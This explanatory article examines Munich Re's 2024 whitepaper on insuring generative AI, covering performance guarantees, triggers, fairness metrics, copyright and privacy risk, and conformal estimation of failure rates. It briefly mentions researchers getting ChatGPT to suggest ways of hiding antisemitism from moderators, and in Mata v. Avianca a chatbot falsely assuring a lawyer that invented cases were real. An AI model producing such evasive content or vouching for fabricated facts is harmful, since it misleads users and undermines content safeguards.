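# Munich Re's 2024 whitepaper on insuring generative AI

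## What did Munich Re publish, and how does its AI performance insurance work?

Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* is an 18-page whitepaper from February 2024 about the losses that generative AI can cause and the terms on which an insurer might cover them. Munich Re is a German reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, but it also sells some insurance directly to businesses. Generative AI models produce new text, images, audio or code from patterns in their training data. Most generative AI applications run on a foundation model, a large general model, such as GPT-4, that many products depend on.

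Trade press coverage dates the paper to mid-February 2024. The Insurer's *Munich Re warns of “significant” AI exposures within insurer portfolios* (2024) appeared on 15 February, and Carrier Management (2024) wrote on 22 February that the paper had been released "late last week". The paper is unsigned, but its last pages list two contacts, the senior underwriter Peter Bärnreuther and a business development manager. Carrier Management credited the text to the company's underwriters and research scientists.

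Munich Re wrote the paper for decision-makers in businesses considering generative AI, and offered them a "risk management recipe" for assessing, pricing and insuring some of the risks. The company had a commercial interest in concluding that insurance should be part of managing those risks. It had sold AI cover since 2018, predicted "broad demand" for more, and ended the paper with an invitation to corporate clients, brokers and other insurers. Michael Berger, then head of its Insure AI team, called the business a strong growth area in an interview for Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*. This commercial interest does not make the paper wrong, but most of the public information about the product comes from people who sell it.

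Insurance is a form of risk transfer in which a business pays a premium, a price agreed in advance, and the insurer takes over a loss that may or may not occur. In their history of cyber insurance and related products, Woods and Wolff (2024) distinguish indemnity insurance, which pays according to the size of the insured's loss, from a warranty, in which a seller guarantees to compensate its customer. aiSure, Munich Re's family of insurance products for losses from AI errors, often combines the two. An AI vendor gives its customers a performance guarantee, a promise to pay if the model misses a stated level, and Munich Re insures the vendor against the cost of those payments.

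The product is based on the premise that even a well-built model makes some mistakes. Better data and more testing lower the error rate but don't bring it to zero. Munich Re calls the remaining risk "residual risk" and offers to insure it.

### From one fraud detector to a product line

According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company issued its first AI policy in 2018, for an anti-fraud model. The client was probably Fraugster, a German-Israeli start-up whose software judged immediately whether an online payment was fraudulent. Sheehan (2018) reported in April that Munich Re's analysts had tested the algorithm's statistical theory, the quality of its checks and the underlying IT, and found it reliable. Munich Re then insured Fraugster against transactions that the software wrongly passed as legitimate. By November, Munich Re had also invested in Fraugster's latest funding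 round (Intelligent Insurer, *Munich Re invests in Fraugster, seals partnership for fraud detection*, 2018), so it owned a share in a company whose software it had judged reliable.

A first policy for a large language model, which produces text, followed in 2019. But Banham (2022) writes in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* that aiSure launched at the end of 2018 and "found few takers". In Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*, Michael von Gablenz, who now runs the team, suggests this was because only a few firms were even experimenting with AI in critical functions in 2018. Business grew as machine learning spread, and Munich Re formed a dedicated team in 2021.

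When the whitepaper was published in 2024, Munich Re had about five years of experience insuring AI, much of it with models that classify or predict, such as those used to detect fraud or faults. Much of the paper is an attempt to apply that experience to generative models, whose output is harder to judge as right or wrong.

### Three forms of cover

The paper lists three versions of aiSure. They differ in who buys the policy and whose loss it pays for.

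*Contractual Liabilities* is for vendors. In Munich Re's example, a vendor guarantees that its fraud detector will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions, and if the model falls short, Munich Re pays for the resulting losses. Munich Re's *Case Study* (2021) on Fraugster describes how payment would work. If the rate of chargebacks (card payments reversed after a dispute) rose above the expected level, Fraugster would compensate its client, and Great Lakes Insurance SE, an insurer in the Munich Re group, would reimburse Fraugster. The policy had exclusions, an upper limit and deductibles (the part of a loss that the insured party bears).

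Vendors buy this cover largely for credibility. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger (2025), in an interview for *Insuring Non-Determinism*, that the team gets more business from vendors than from companies protecting their own operations. Most of these vendors are start-ups that may have a good product but that large customers don't know yet. He compared the cover to a certificate from TÜV Süd, a German testing body, except that Munich Re also puts money behind its assessment. IT security was by far the biggest field, followed by renewable energy.

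*Own Damages* is for a company that relies on a model in its own operations. The paper's example is a carmaker that uses AI for the final quality control before cars go to dealers. If the model's error rate drifts past an agreed threshold and substandard cars go out, the policy pays the carmaker's losses. Munich Re's *aiSelf*, a page on an earlier version of this cover, gives the example of a bank that replaces its property valuers with its own model. Munich Re pays if the model makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". This is a more unusual test than an error rate, because someone has to establish what a competent valuer would have said about a house that no valuer looked at.

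*General Liabilities* covers lawsuits. Munich Re's hypothetical example is a university that uses an opaque model to handle applications and faces a class action alleging that the model discriminated against protected groups. The legal theory is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. Unlike claims under the other two forms, a claim under this one depends on what plaintiffs allege and courts decide as well as on how the model performs. Munich Re attaches extra conditions when the model is generative.

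### How Munich Re examines a model

Before offering cover, Munich Re carries out what it calls technical due diligence, a review of how the client built, tested and monitors the model. Bärnreuther said this starts with a short form asking about the use case, the model and how the client measures performance, after which Munich Re's data scientists talk to the client's. Prosiegel (2023), then the company's underwriting lead for AI risks in North America, laid out the later stages in *Insuring AI*, a set of slides for a seminar of actuaries.

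The review of the process comes first, starting with the business problem the model is meant to solve and the consequences of a wrong answer. As Berger explained in Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications*, the insurer and vendor work out together where the model predicts robustly, and Munich Re will not guarantee its performance outside those limits.

Reviewers then ask where the training examples came from, who labelled them and whether the labelling will stay consistent over the model's life. A fraud detector trained on unrepresentative transactions can score well in testing but perform poorly in use. Reviewers also check that the testing is statistically sound.

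The last part of the process review concerns monitoring and updating, because a model that was good on the day of the test can go bad without anyone touching it. Prosiegel's slides separate two ways this happens. Write X for the inputs a model receives and Y for the correct answer. The data that the model meets then follow a joint distribution that splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

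The first factor, P(X), is how often each kind of input occurs, and the second, P(Y | X), is how likely each answer is, given the input. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone. For example, if an online shop starts selling abroad, its fraud detector receives unfamiliar kinds of purchase, but the signs of fraud may not change. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), which means the right answer for the same input is now different.

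Munich Re has paid for losses from something close to the latter. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger about an insured model for credit card fraud that had learned to treat short-term hotel bookings as a strong sign of fraud. During the Covid lockdowns, ordinary people began booking that way. The model flagged more honest customers and missed more fraud, and its developers could not retrain it fast enough to prevent several small losses. There was probably some covariate shift as well, since such bookings also became more common. He now wants to know how quickly a client's team could retrain and redeploy a model if this happened again. Policies run for one year, so Munich Re can reassess before renewing.

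The performance records come after the process, and Prosiegel divided them into stress tests, variation over time and variation over subsets. A stress test shows how the model performs under unusually difficult conditions. The record over time shows whether last year's accuracy was steady or an average of good and bad months. Subsets matter because a high overall score can hide poor performance on a subset. For example, a detector that catches 99% of all fraud might catch far less of it among airline tickets, so a customer who sells mainly airline tickets would not get the advertised performance.

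Munich Re uses all this to estimate how likely the model is to underperform and how badly. Berger told Emerj that this step involves finding the probability distribution of the client's own performance metric, then choosing a guarantee threshold that suits it. A more robust model gets a lower premium, and a more ambitious guarantee also changes the price. One start-up that finds faults in solar panels guaranteed its customers 100% detection and no false alarms. This did not alarm Bärnreuther, because the start-up had a lot of data on which to base a price. How well the method works for clients with less data is a harder, statistical question.

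### What sets off a payment

The policy needs a trigger, the event that obliges the insurer to pay. Berger described two kinds in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024). Munich Re can pay for every error, starting with the first, or it can pay only after an error statistic crosses the underperformance threshold in the contract.

Suppose a vendor guarantees that its fraud detector will catch 99% of frauds, and the detector faces 10,000 frauds worth $100 each. It catches 98.6% of them and misses 140, while the guarantee allowed for 100 misses.

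- If the contract covers only the misses beyond the threshold, the insurer pays for 40 of them: $4,000.
- If the contract covers every miss, the insurer pays for all 140: $14,000.

The $10,000 difference between the two is the cost of the expected errors. Under the threshold contract, the customer bears that cost, and the premium has to cover only bad luck and drift. Under the other contract, the insurer can expect to pay $10,000 even when the model performs exactly as advertised, so it has to collect at least that much in premiums, and the vendor or its customers end up prepaying for routine mistakes. In his slides, Prosiegel favours the threshold approach and compares AI insurance to reinsurance. A reinsurer covers losses above what the original insurer expected, and an AI insurer can similarly cover errors above what the tests predicted.

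Munich Re's examples do not settle on one design. In the paper, the vendor guarantees 99% and the promised payout is one "amounting to the losses incurred", which could mean either sum. In the FAQ, the same fraud detector is guaranteed to catch *all* fraud, and any missed case leads to a payment. Berger told Emerj that the payout depends on the size of the shortfall, which fits the $4,000 reading. He said this limits what anyone can gain by exaggerating a failure. A contract that paid for every miss once the model fell below 99% would make exaggeration more rewarding. The insurer would pay nothing for 100 misses but $10,100 for 101, so both sides would have a strong reason to dispute the label on a single transaction.

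Neither trigger requires anyone to have done anything wrong. Liability insurance ordinarily pays when the insured is legally responsible for someone's loss, which often means proving negligence. Berger argued that an AI model can cause a loss without anyone being negligent. He cited a fraud-detection claim in which the model happened to receive more difficult cases than its training data contained. The data scientists had made no mistake and the underlying data had not changed systematically, but performance dropped and Munich Re faced a claim. Requiring proof of negligence would have defeated the purpose of such a policy. A measured error rate is also quicker to establish than fault, provided that someone has recorded both the model's predictions and the true outcomes, and Berger said the vendors keep those records. The discrimination cover differs in that a lawsuit triggers it.

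### The product since the paper

In February 2026 Munich Re began to supply aiSure through another insurer. Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, reported that a partnership with Mosaic, a specialist insurer, offers AI vendors up to 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic underwrites and markets the policies, and Munich Re contributes technical expertise and analytics. This arrangement is closer to Munich Re's usual business of reinsurance. Two years earlier, Berger had said that the team worked mainly through the group's own primary insurers. In an interview with Insurance Business, he put the limits at €5 million to €50 million per model.

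The insurance still works much as it did in 2018. Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at Mosaic, said in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* that each policy sets its own threshold, such as a valuation model coming within 10% of the final sale price or a quality-control system finding 95% of defects. The policies leave outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to the customer's existing cyber and technology insurance. Munich Re has widened the liability version, which now covers claims over intellectual property, hallucinations (plausible but false output) and regulatory fines as well as discrimination, according to its current product page, *aiSure*.

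Berger described another kind of claim, in which a systematic change in the data went uncorrected for a couple of months while a client's automated decisions lost it money. This may be the hotel-booking case again. He said that Munich Re had not really seen a loss caused by a data science team's mistake. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that the product has claims experience behind it, but gave no figures. Premium rates, full policy wording and claims totals do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether eight years of premiums have covered the losses.

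## Which risks of generative AI does the paper call insurable, and on what conditions?

Munich Re ranks the risks of generative AI by how well an insurer can measure them. It says it can cover hallucination, false information and harmful content if the client meets a list of requirements. It considers discrimination insurable "under certain guardrails". To cover violations of intellectual property and privacy, the insurer and client would first have to agree on a definition narrower than the legal one. Munich Re does not insure environmental harm.

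Munich Re expresses every insurable risk as an error rate, which it already knows how to price. Berger called this a "translation" in his interview with Risk & Insurance. The method works best when everyone agrees on what counts as an error.

### Hallucination, false information and harmful content

Berger considered a hallucination "just an error" when the user has asked for a factually correct answer. Recognising one is difficult because a contract, for example, has many acceptable summaries, whereas a fraud detector is simply right or wrong about each transaction. A false statement in a summary may go unnoticed for a long time. Performance also varies by task. According to the paper, GPT-4 scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, but considerably lower on the quantitative part, so a single error rate for the whole model would be a poor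 guide to its reliability in any particular use.

Munich Re therefore insures a narrow application. For example, a policy for a bank's chatbot that answers questions about its mortgages would cover that task alone, and the developer would restrict the topics and format of queries. The bank and the insurer would also agree on what counts as a false answer. They can compare answers in the model's latent space, the numerical form in which it represents meaning, so they don't need to agree on one correct wording. The tests should cover the whole range of permitted queries, or at least a representative sample. If the data are too sensitive for that, as in medicine or law, continuous testing with human feedback can replace these tests. The policy pays if the chatbot misses the agreed threshold and this causes damage.

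These conditions rule out much of what people do with chatbots. Munich Re's example of hallucination is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York in which a lawyer cited nonexistent court decisions that ChatGPT had generated. He had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. He could not have bought the cover that the paper describes, because he was using a general-purpose chatbot for open-ended research, without a bounded task or an agreed test.

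Harmful content is harder to insure on the basis of test results. Munich Re classes it as one more deviation from expected output, but in one of its examples, researchers got ChatGPT to suggest ways of hiding antisemitism from a social network's moderators. A representative test estimates how often ordinary queries go wrong, not how often a malicious user will find queries that work. Elsewhere in the paper, Munich Re says more cautiously that insurance "might become a viable part of the solution".

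The choice of definition can even change which model looks safer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced, penalises models for guessing when they could admit that they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model could not answer correctly on which it guessed. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and in October 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false, because the rate leaves out every question that it got right. Consider two hypothetical models, each facing 1,000 questions:

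| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Model B | 300 | 140 | 560 | 20% | 140 |

Model B has a much lower hallucination rate but gives more wrong answers. If each wrong answer costs the same, model B is more expensive to insure. The bank would also have to decide whether 560 refusals count as underperformance. The benchmark's questions are hard, and the best accuracy listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 68%. Neither company's figure would predict how often a mortgage chatbot misstates an interest rate.

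### When the foundation model changes

The developer of a foundation model can update it at any time. With models set to maximum effort, the hallucination rate measured by Artificial Analysis (2026) fell from 92% to 51% when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, then rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. An application that moved to each new version would have had a different risk each time.

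In 2024, Munich Re's evidence for this problem was a study that it said showed GPT-4's performance "degrades significantly over time". *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

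Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the study by Chen and colleagues showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of ability. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 nearly always guessed "composite". Chen and colleagues later added composites too and still found a drop in accuracy. But they chose theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had removed numbers with small factors. This may explain why the March model did well in one test and badly in the other.

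The distinction between a model losing an ability and changing its behaviour matters less to an insurer than to a scientist. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that changed behaviour can break a product even if the ability remains. A policy that pays out based on measured performance would pay in either case, although a vendor might fix changed behaviour more cheaply by rewriting its prompts.

Munich Re requires closer monitoring from vendors that build on someone else's model, and it lists three ways to modify the policy. For example, a vendor might guarantee a bank that 97% of its chatbot's answers will be acceptable. If the usual rate is 98% and an update cuts it to 95%, the chatbot falls below the guarantee.

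- **Pause the cover.** The insurer suspends the guarantee or the policy, and the bank bears any losses in the meantime.
- **Move the threshold.** The guarantee drops to, say, 94%. The insurer's risk stays about the same, but the bank has to tolerate more mistakes before anyone compensates it.
- **Change the fee.** The guarantee stays at 97% and the price rises. Since the chatbot will now probably miss the target, the new price could approach the expected payout.

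All of these protect the insurer against a decline it can see. A pause is the harshest for the customer, because Munich Re could invoke it when a significant decline is merely "expected", and the paper gives no figure for "significant" and no notice period. In the hotel-booking case, Munich Re paid for losses while a client struggled to retrain its own fraud model. A similar client with a pause clause might get nothing. But Munich Re has a reason to want the clause, since one update could harm many insured applications at once.

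### Discrimination

To insure against discrimination, Munich Re wants to agree with the client on a fairness metric that suits the application and on how much disparity to tolerate. But reasonable metrics conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions. A score should mean the same thing in each group, so that 80% of the people with a score of 80% turn out positive whichever group they belong to. The groups should also have the same average score among people who are in fact positive, and the same average score among people who are in fact negative.

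Suppose hiring software estimates the chance that an applicant would do the job well, and gives everyone a score of either 80% or 20%.

| | Group 1 (100 applicants) | Group 2 (100 applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Score 80%: would do well / would not | 40 / 10 | 16 / 4 |
| Score 20%: would do well / would not | 10 / 40 | 16 / 64 |

The scores mean the same thing in both groups. But if the employer interviews only the high scorers, it sees 40 of the 50 good candidates in group 1 (80%) and only 16 of the 32 in group 2 (50%). The good candidates' average score is 68% in group 1 and 50% in group 2. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no method of scoring, human or algorithmic, can meet all three conditions unless the groups have the same share of positives or the predictions are perfect.

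All three of this theorem's conditions compare groups, so it does not show the broader claim Munich Re cites it for, that nobody can achieve group fairness and individual fairness (treating similar people similarly) together. The theorem also concerns scores that can be checked against a right answer. Berger's example of bias in generative AI was an image model that mostly drew people at social services as Black or Asian and a "productive person" as a white man. There is no correct portrait of a productive person, so the parties would need some other metric, such as each group's share of the images.

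Munich Re acknowledges that passing the agreed test does not decide a lawsuit. The metric helps the insurer set a price, but it is not the legal standard a court would apply. The hiring software above passes a test of whether scores mean the same thing in both groups, yet the employer interviews 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. A long-standing US guideline treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a sign of adverse impact, and group 2's rate is only two-fifths of group 1's.

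The losses can also be large, because many companies may use the same model and Munich Re expects class actions to be the norm. A tutoring company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle claims that its hiring software discriminated against older applicants, according to Munich Re's *Mind the Gap*. If a hundred employers used the same software and each paid that much, the total would be $36.5 million. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed an age discrimination claim over a vendor's screening tools to proceed as a nationwide collective action in *Mobley v. Workday*.

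Munich Re's researchers have since worked on a different notion of fairness, which requires that a prediction would be the same if the person's sex, race or other protected attribute were different. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that produces a set of possible answers containing the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method scores every candidate answer for the actual person and for each counterfactual version, then combines the scores in a way that ignores which version is real. The resulting sets meet this fairness requirement even if the underlying model does not.

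The proof needs a causal model that specifies, for example, how a woman's test scores and work history would have differed had she been a man. It also assumes that her unobserved characteristics are independent of her sex and that the model can recover them exactly from the data. Opposing experts in a lawsuit could easily disagree about all of this.

### Intellectual property and privacy

Munich Re is most hesitant about insuring copyright and privacy risks, where the law was unsettled and the legal concepts vague. To get a probability anyway, it proposes either training the model with a technique that comes with a mathematical guarantee or testing an ordinary model.

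For copyright, the guarantee is near access-freeness, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) defined in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. For each copyrighted work C, take a "safe" model that never had access to C. In the strict version of the definition, the real model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

The same bound then holds for the probability of producing anything substantially similar to C. If the safe model would produce a near-copy by chance once in a billion attempts, and k is 10, the real model does so at most 1,024 times in a billion, or about once in a million, which seems like a figure an insurer could use.

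But the bound applies to each prompt separately, while a policy covers a year of prompts. With a bound of one in a million per prompt, ten million such prompts could produce about ten copies of the same work. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, also proved that a model can satisfy the definition and still let users extract training data word for word. They can use a series of prompts that each extract a little, or sometimes a single prompt that describes only the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

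For privacy, the guarantee is differential privacy. Let T be a randomised training method, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. T is differentially private if, for every model m that it might produce,

e^(−ε) × Pr[T(D′) = m] ≤ Pr[T(D) = m] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(D′) = m]

With ε = 0.1, including someone's record raises the probability that training produces any given model by at most about 11%, so an observer can learn little from the finished model about whether the record was used. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

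Differential privacy constrains the model itself, while near access-freeness constrains only its output. Vyas and colleagues describe a model whose weights contain the whole training set but which never reproduces any of it. This model completely violates differential privacy, but its output may not infringe any copyright. Cohen proved that differential privacy limits copying if the developer has removed duplicates from the training data, including other items derived from the same work. However, he considers it unrealistic to assemble enough such data to train a foundation model, so testing is the realistic option for most commercial products.

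To estimate how often privacy losses will occur, Munich Re suggests simulating many attacks, such as attempts to reconstruct training records, and measuring how often they succeed. The insurer would also need to know how often real attackers try. Some leaks involve no attack, as when Samsung engineers typed source code into ChatGPT in 2023. Neither simulated attacks nor privacy-preserving training would have prevented that leak.

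For copyright, the test is how often the model's output is too similar to a protected work. In *Safer Prompts*, a study with Munich Re co-authors, Reißinger, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 the captions of 5,000 of its training images. For 67 captions, the output scored above 0.85 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. They then generated 75 new images for each of those 67 captions. With the captions alone, 41.4% of the images scored above 0.85. Adding instructions to work through steps towards an original image reduced this to 9.6%, but the images were less attractive.

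The threshold of 0.85 came from earlier work on removing duplicate images from training data and has no legal standing. US courts ask whether the defendant had access to the work and whether the two works are substantially similar, which some courts judge by how an ordinary audience would perceive them. Munich Re researchers Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, used human evaluators to assess images of 50 copyrighted characters, partly because distance metrics miss some obvious infringements. The best combination of prompts cut infringement by 98%, but two of the three models still produced some infringing images. The evaluators considered one image of Pikachu infringing despite its new clothes and colours.

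Von Gablenz has said the company uses its research in pricing and underwriting (Munich Re, *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*). Munich Re has also gone further than the paper. In 2024 it planned to move from performance-based cover to full liability insurance as the law became clearer. It now advertises an aiSure IP Liability policy for providers and users of generative AI (Munich Re, *Frequently Asked Questions*). The policy covers lawsuits over output "substantially similar" to a protected work, including legal costs. HSB, another insurer in the group, announced AI liability cover in March 2026 that includes privacy and copyright claims, subject to regulators' approval (Business Wire).

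The law has become only somewhat clearer. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Two days after the ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that its models had memorised and reproduced. Only the German case was about what a model produced, the risk Munich Re says its policy covers. A settlement over pirated training data would probably fall outside that description.

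In the paper, Munich Re warned that a business using a model could face a claim of wilful infringement, with statutory damages of up to $150,000 each time, if it knows the training data may include unlicensed works. According to the FAQ, users "must assume" that the training data contain many protected images, so a buyer should ask whether the policy would pay for wilful infringement.

### Environmental harm

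The paper's last risk category is the energy and water that generative AI consumes. Munich Re cites a 2019 estimate that training one model can emit more than 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, almost five times what a car emits over its lifetime. That estimate covers an automated search through many model designs, which takes far more computing than an ordinary training run.

Munich Re does not insure this harm and says its effects are still being explored. A more basic obstacle is that the harm is not a matter of chance, because a developer knows that training a model will use electricity. The paper suggests that insurers could instead issue guidelines on how often to retrain. Berger described something closer to an insurable event, in which a model loses accuracy faster than expected and its owner has to pay for more retraining than planned.

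## Can an insurer measure AI failure well enough to price it?

To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often a model is likely to fail. To decide how much capital to hold, it also needs to know how many of its insured models could fail in the same year. Test data can give a reasonable estimate of a single model's failure rate while conditions stay the same, but the public evidence on how often insured models fail together is much weaker.

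Car insurers set prices using long records of past claims. Munich Re acknowledged in the whitepaper that loss data for AI were limited, but it can test a model on thousands of past cases before selling a policy. In its FAQ, Munich Re says it can price performance risk automatically and in real time, and refers readers to two of its research papers. The papers estimate the probability of failure but don't calculate a premium.

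### How often one model fails

The earlier of the two papers, *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), is by researchers at Munich Re and the University of Oxford. They studied models that predict a number, such as the health of a battery, to find out how often a model's error would exceed what its user can tolerate.

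The method builds on conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to put a range around its next prediction. Suppose a model values houses. The insurer collects a calibration set of 1,000 sales that were not in the model's training data and calculates how far each valuation was from the sale price. If the next sale comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in a ranking of all the errors by size, so there is at least a 90% chance that it will be no larger than the 901st smallest calibration error. If that calibration error is $18,000, a range of $18,000 either side of the valuation will contain the sale price at least 90% of the time.

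In general, for n calibration errors and an acceptable chance α of missing the true value, the range extends either side of the prediction by the k-th smallest error, where

k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

This works for any distribution of errors, so the insurer doesn't have to assume that they follow a bell curve.

Singh and colleagues inverted the method because an insurer already knows the tolerance from the contract and wants to find α. The insurer looks for the widest conformal range that fits within the tolerance, and uses the chance that the true value falls outside that range as its estimate of α.

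Suppose the tolerance is $30,000 and 23 of the 1,000 calibration errors exceed it. The widest range that fits extends to the 977th smallest error. The next error will fall outside this range if it ranks anywhere from 978th to 1,001st, which is 24 of the 1,001 places. The estimate is therefore 24/1,001, or about 2.4%. It is conservative because every error above $30,000 also falls outside the slightly narrower range. (A simplified formula in the paper's appendix gives 23/1,001, but the main formula gives 24.)

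In this simple case, the estimate is almost the same as the observed error rate of 2.3%. The correction matters more in small samples. A model with no errors in 50 tests gets an estimate of 1/51, or about 2%, while one with no errors in 10,000 tests gets about 0.01%. This helps explain why Bärnreuther was comfortable with the solar-panel start-up, which promised perfect detection and had a lot of data.

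The proof of conservatism applies to the average over all the calibration sets the insurer might have drawn, and any one set can contain unusually few errors. If the model's true failure rate were 3%, the chance of seeing 23 or fewer large errors in 1,000 sales would still be about 11%. A standard 95% upper confidence limit for the same data is about 3.2%. If a policy covered every large error in 10,000 valuations a year, at an average cost of $5,000 per error, expected annual losses would be $1.2 million at a failure rate of 2.4% and $1.6 million at 3.2%.

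Singh and colleagues tested the method on simulated data so they could compare its estimates with the true failure rate. The quantity being predicted had a mean of about 85 and a standard deviation of about 20, and they set the tolerance at 10. They used four kinds of model, which explained between 46% and 89% of the variation. The datasets had 100 to 1,000 points, with 100 random splits into training and test data. On average, the method overstated the risk of failure for every model and dataset size, as intended. Its estimates varied less from trial to trial with more data or a better model.

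They also compared ways of using the data. Setting aside a calibration set, as in the house example, gave the most variable estimates. Two alternatives that reuse the training data were steadier. For one, jackknife+, the theory guarantees only that the true failure rate is at most twice the average estimate, but in the experiments the estimates were conservative without doubling.

### When conditions change

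The 2.4% is an average over all houses. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 sales were rural and the model made large errors on 8 of them (16%), compared with 15 of the 950 urban sales (1.6%). An insurer that charged every lender the same price would lose money on those that lend mainly in rural areas. The insurer can test large subgroups separately, but Singh and colleagues note that, in general, no method of this kind can guarantee its stated error rate for each individual input.

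If only the mix of houses changes (covariate shift), the insurer can reweight the calibration data. Each calibration case gets the weight

w(x) = frequency of x in use ÷ frequency of x in the calibration data

If rural sales rise from 5% to 20% of the total, each rural sale gets a weight of 4 and each urban sale a weight of 0.84. The 23 large errors then count as about 45, and the estimated failure rate rises from 2.3% to 4.5%.

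In a second simulation, Singh and colleagues varied the strength of the shift. With a strong shift, only the weighted methods remained conservative on average, and their estimates varied widely. The researchers assumed they knew the correct weights. An insurer can estimate them once it has seen the new inputs, but it sets the premium before the year begins. Weighting also cannot help if the calibration data contain no rural houses.

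Concept drift, a change in the right answers themselves, is worse. If house prices fall by 15%, last year's sales no longer show how accurate the model is, however the insurer weights them. House valuation systems lost more than $300 million because they failed to adjust when prices dropped, according to the podcast Data Science Conversations' summary of an episode on Munich Re's AI insurance. Singh and colleagues left such shifts to future work.

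Drift is especially important for policies that pay only when a model's error rate crosses a threshold. Suppose a vendor guarantees that no more than 3% of 10,000 valuations will be badly wrong. If the true rate stays at 2.4% and the errors are independent, the chance of breaking the guarantee through bad luck is less than one in 10,000. When such a policy pays, it is probably because the calibration data were misleading or something changed during the year. The insurer is therefore mostly covering events that the calibration data are little help in predicting, and has to price that cover by judgement, using evidence such as how quickly the client can retrain the model.

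### From numbers to text

The second paper cited in Munich Re's FAQ applies the inverted method to classification, where the model chooses from a list of categories. In *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024) found that the original version overestimated the risk too much to be useful. They changed it to use the smallest conformal set that contains the model's answer, instead of the largest range that fits inside the tolerance. This made the estimates more accurate, but the proof that they are conservative no longer applies.

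Ghandwani and colleagues tested the new version on five image datasets, averaging over 100 random splits. It remained conservative on average for most models, and generally did best on the three datasets with fewer categories. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, it overstated the risk too much, and a simpler method that groups predictions by the model's stated confidence was more accurate for several models. They wrote that the method still needed to be extended to changing data, which they said most practical problems involve.

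Munich Re's researchers then tested conformal prediction on language models facing unfamiliar subjects. The method produces a set of answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, multiple-choice questions with six options. They calibrated the method on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model fell well short of 90% on some pairs, and several did so on more than half.

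They converted each question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a classifier to tell the old subject's questions from the new one's. They used this to give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new subject's. This raised the median coverage for all 16 models but made the answer sets somewhat larger. However, the guaranteed coverage is below 90%, by an amount that depends on how differently the model behaves on the two subjects. An insurer cannot measure that difference without correct answers for the new subject.

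Lin and colleagues did not invert their method to estimate a failure rate, and they wrote that open-ended text would need new ways to score answers. For a mortgage chatbot, the insurer can still use the whitepaper's approach and have someone mark each answer as acceptable or not. If 23 of 1,000 answers fail, the estimate is again 24/1,001. But the estimate depends on accurate marking. If the graders miss a quarter of the failures, 23 recorded failures imply about 31 real ones.

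### How often many models fail together

Insurance usually becomes more predictable as an insurer sells more policies, because unrelated losses average out. Accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses under many policies at once, undermines this averaging. In the whitepaper, Munich Re wrote that "we are still at the beginning" of understanding how AI risks depend on one another.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Leung, Zhang and colleagues consider reliance on a few foundation models the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argued that insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but could not readily price a mistake by an AI provider that affected many clients at once.

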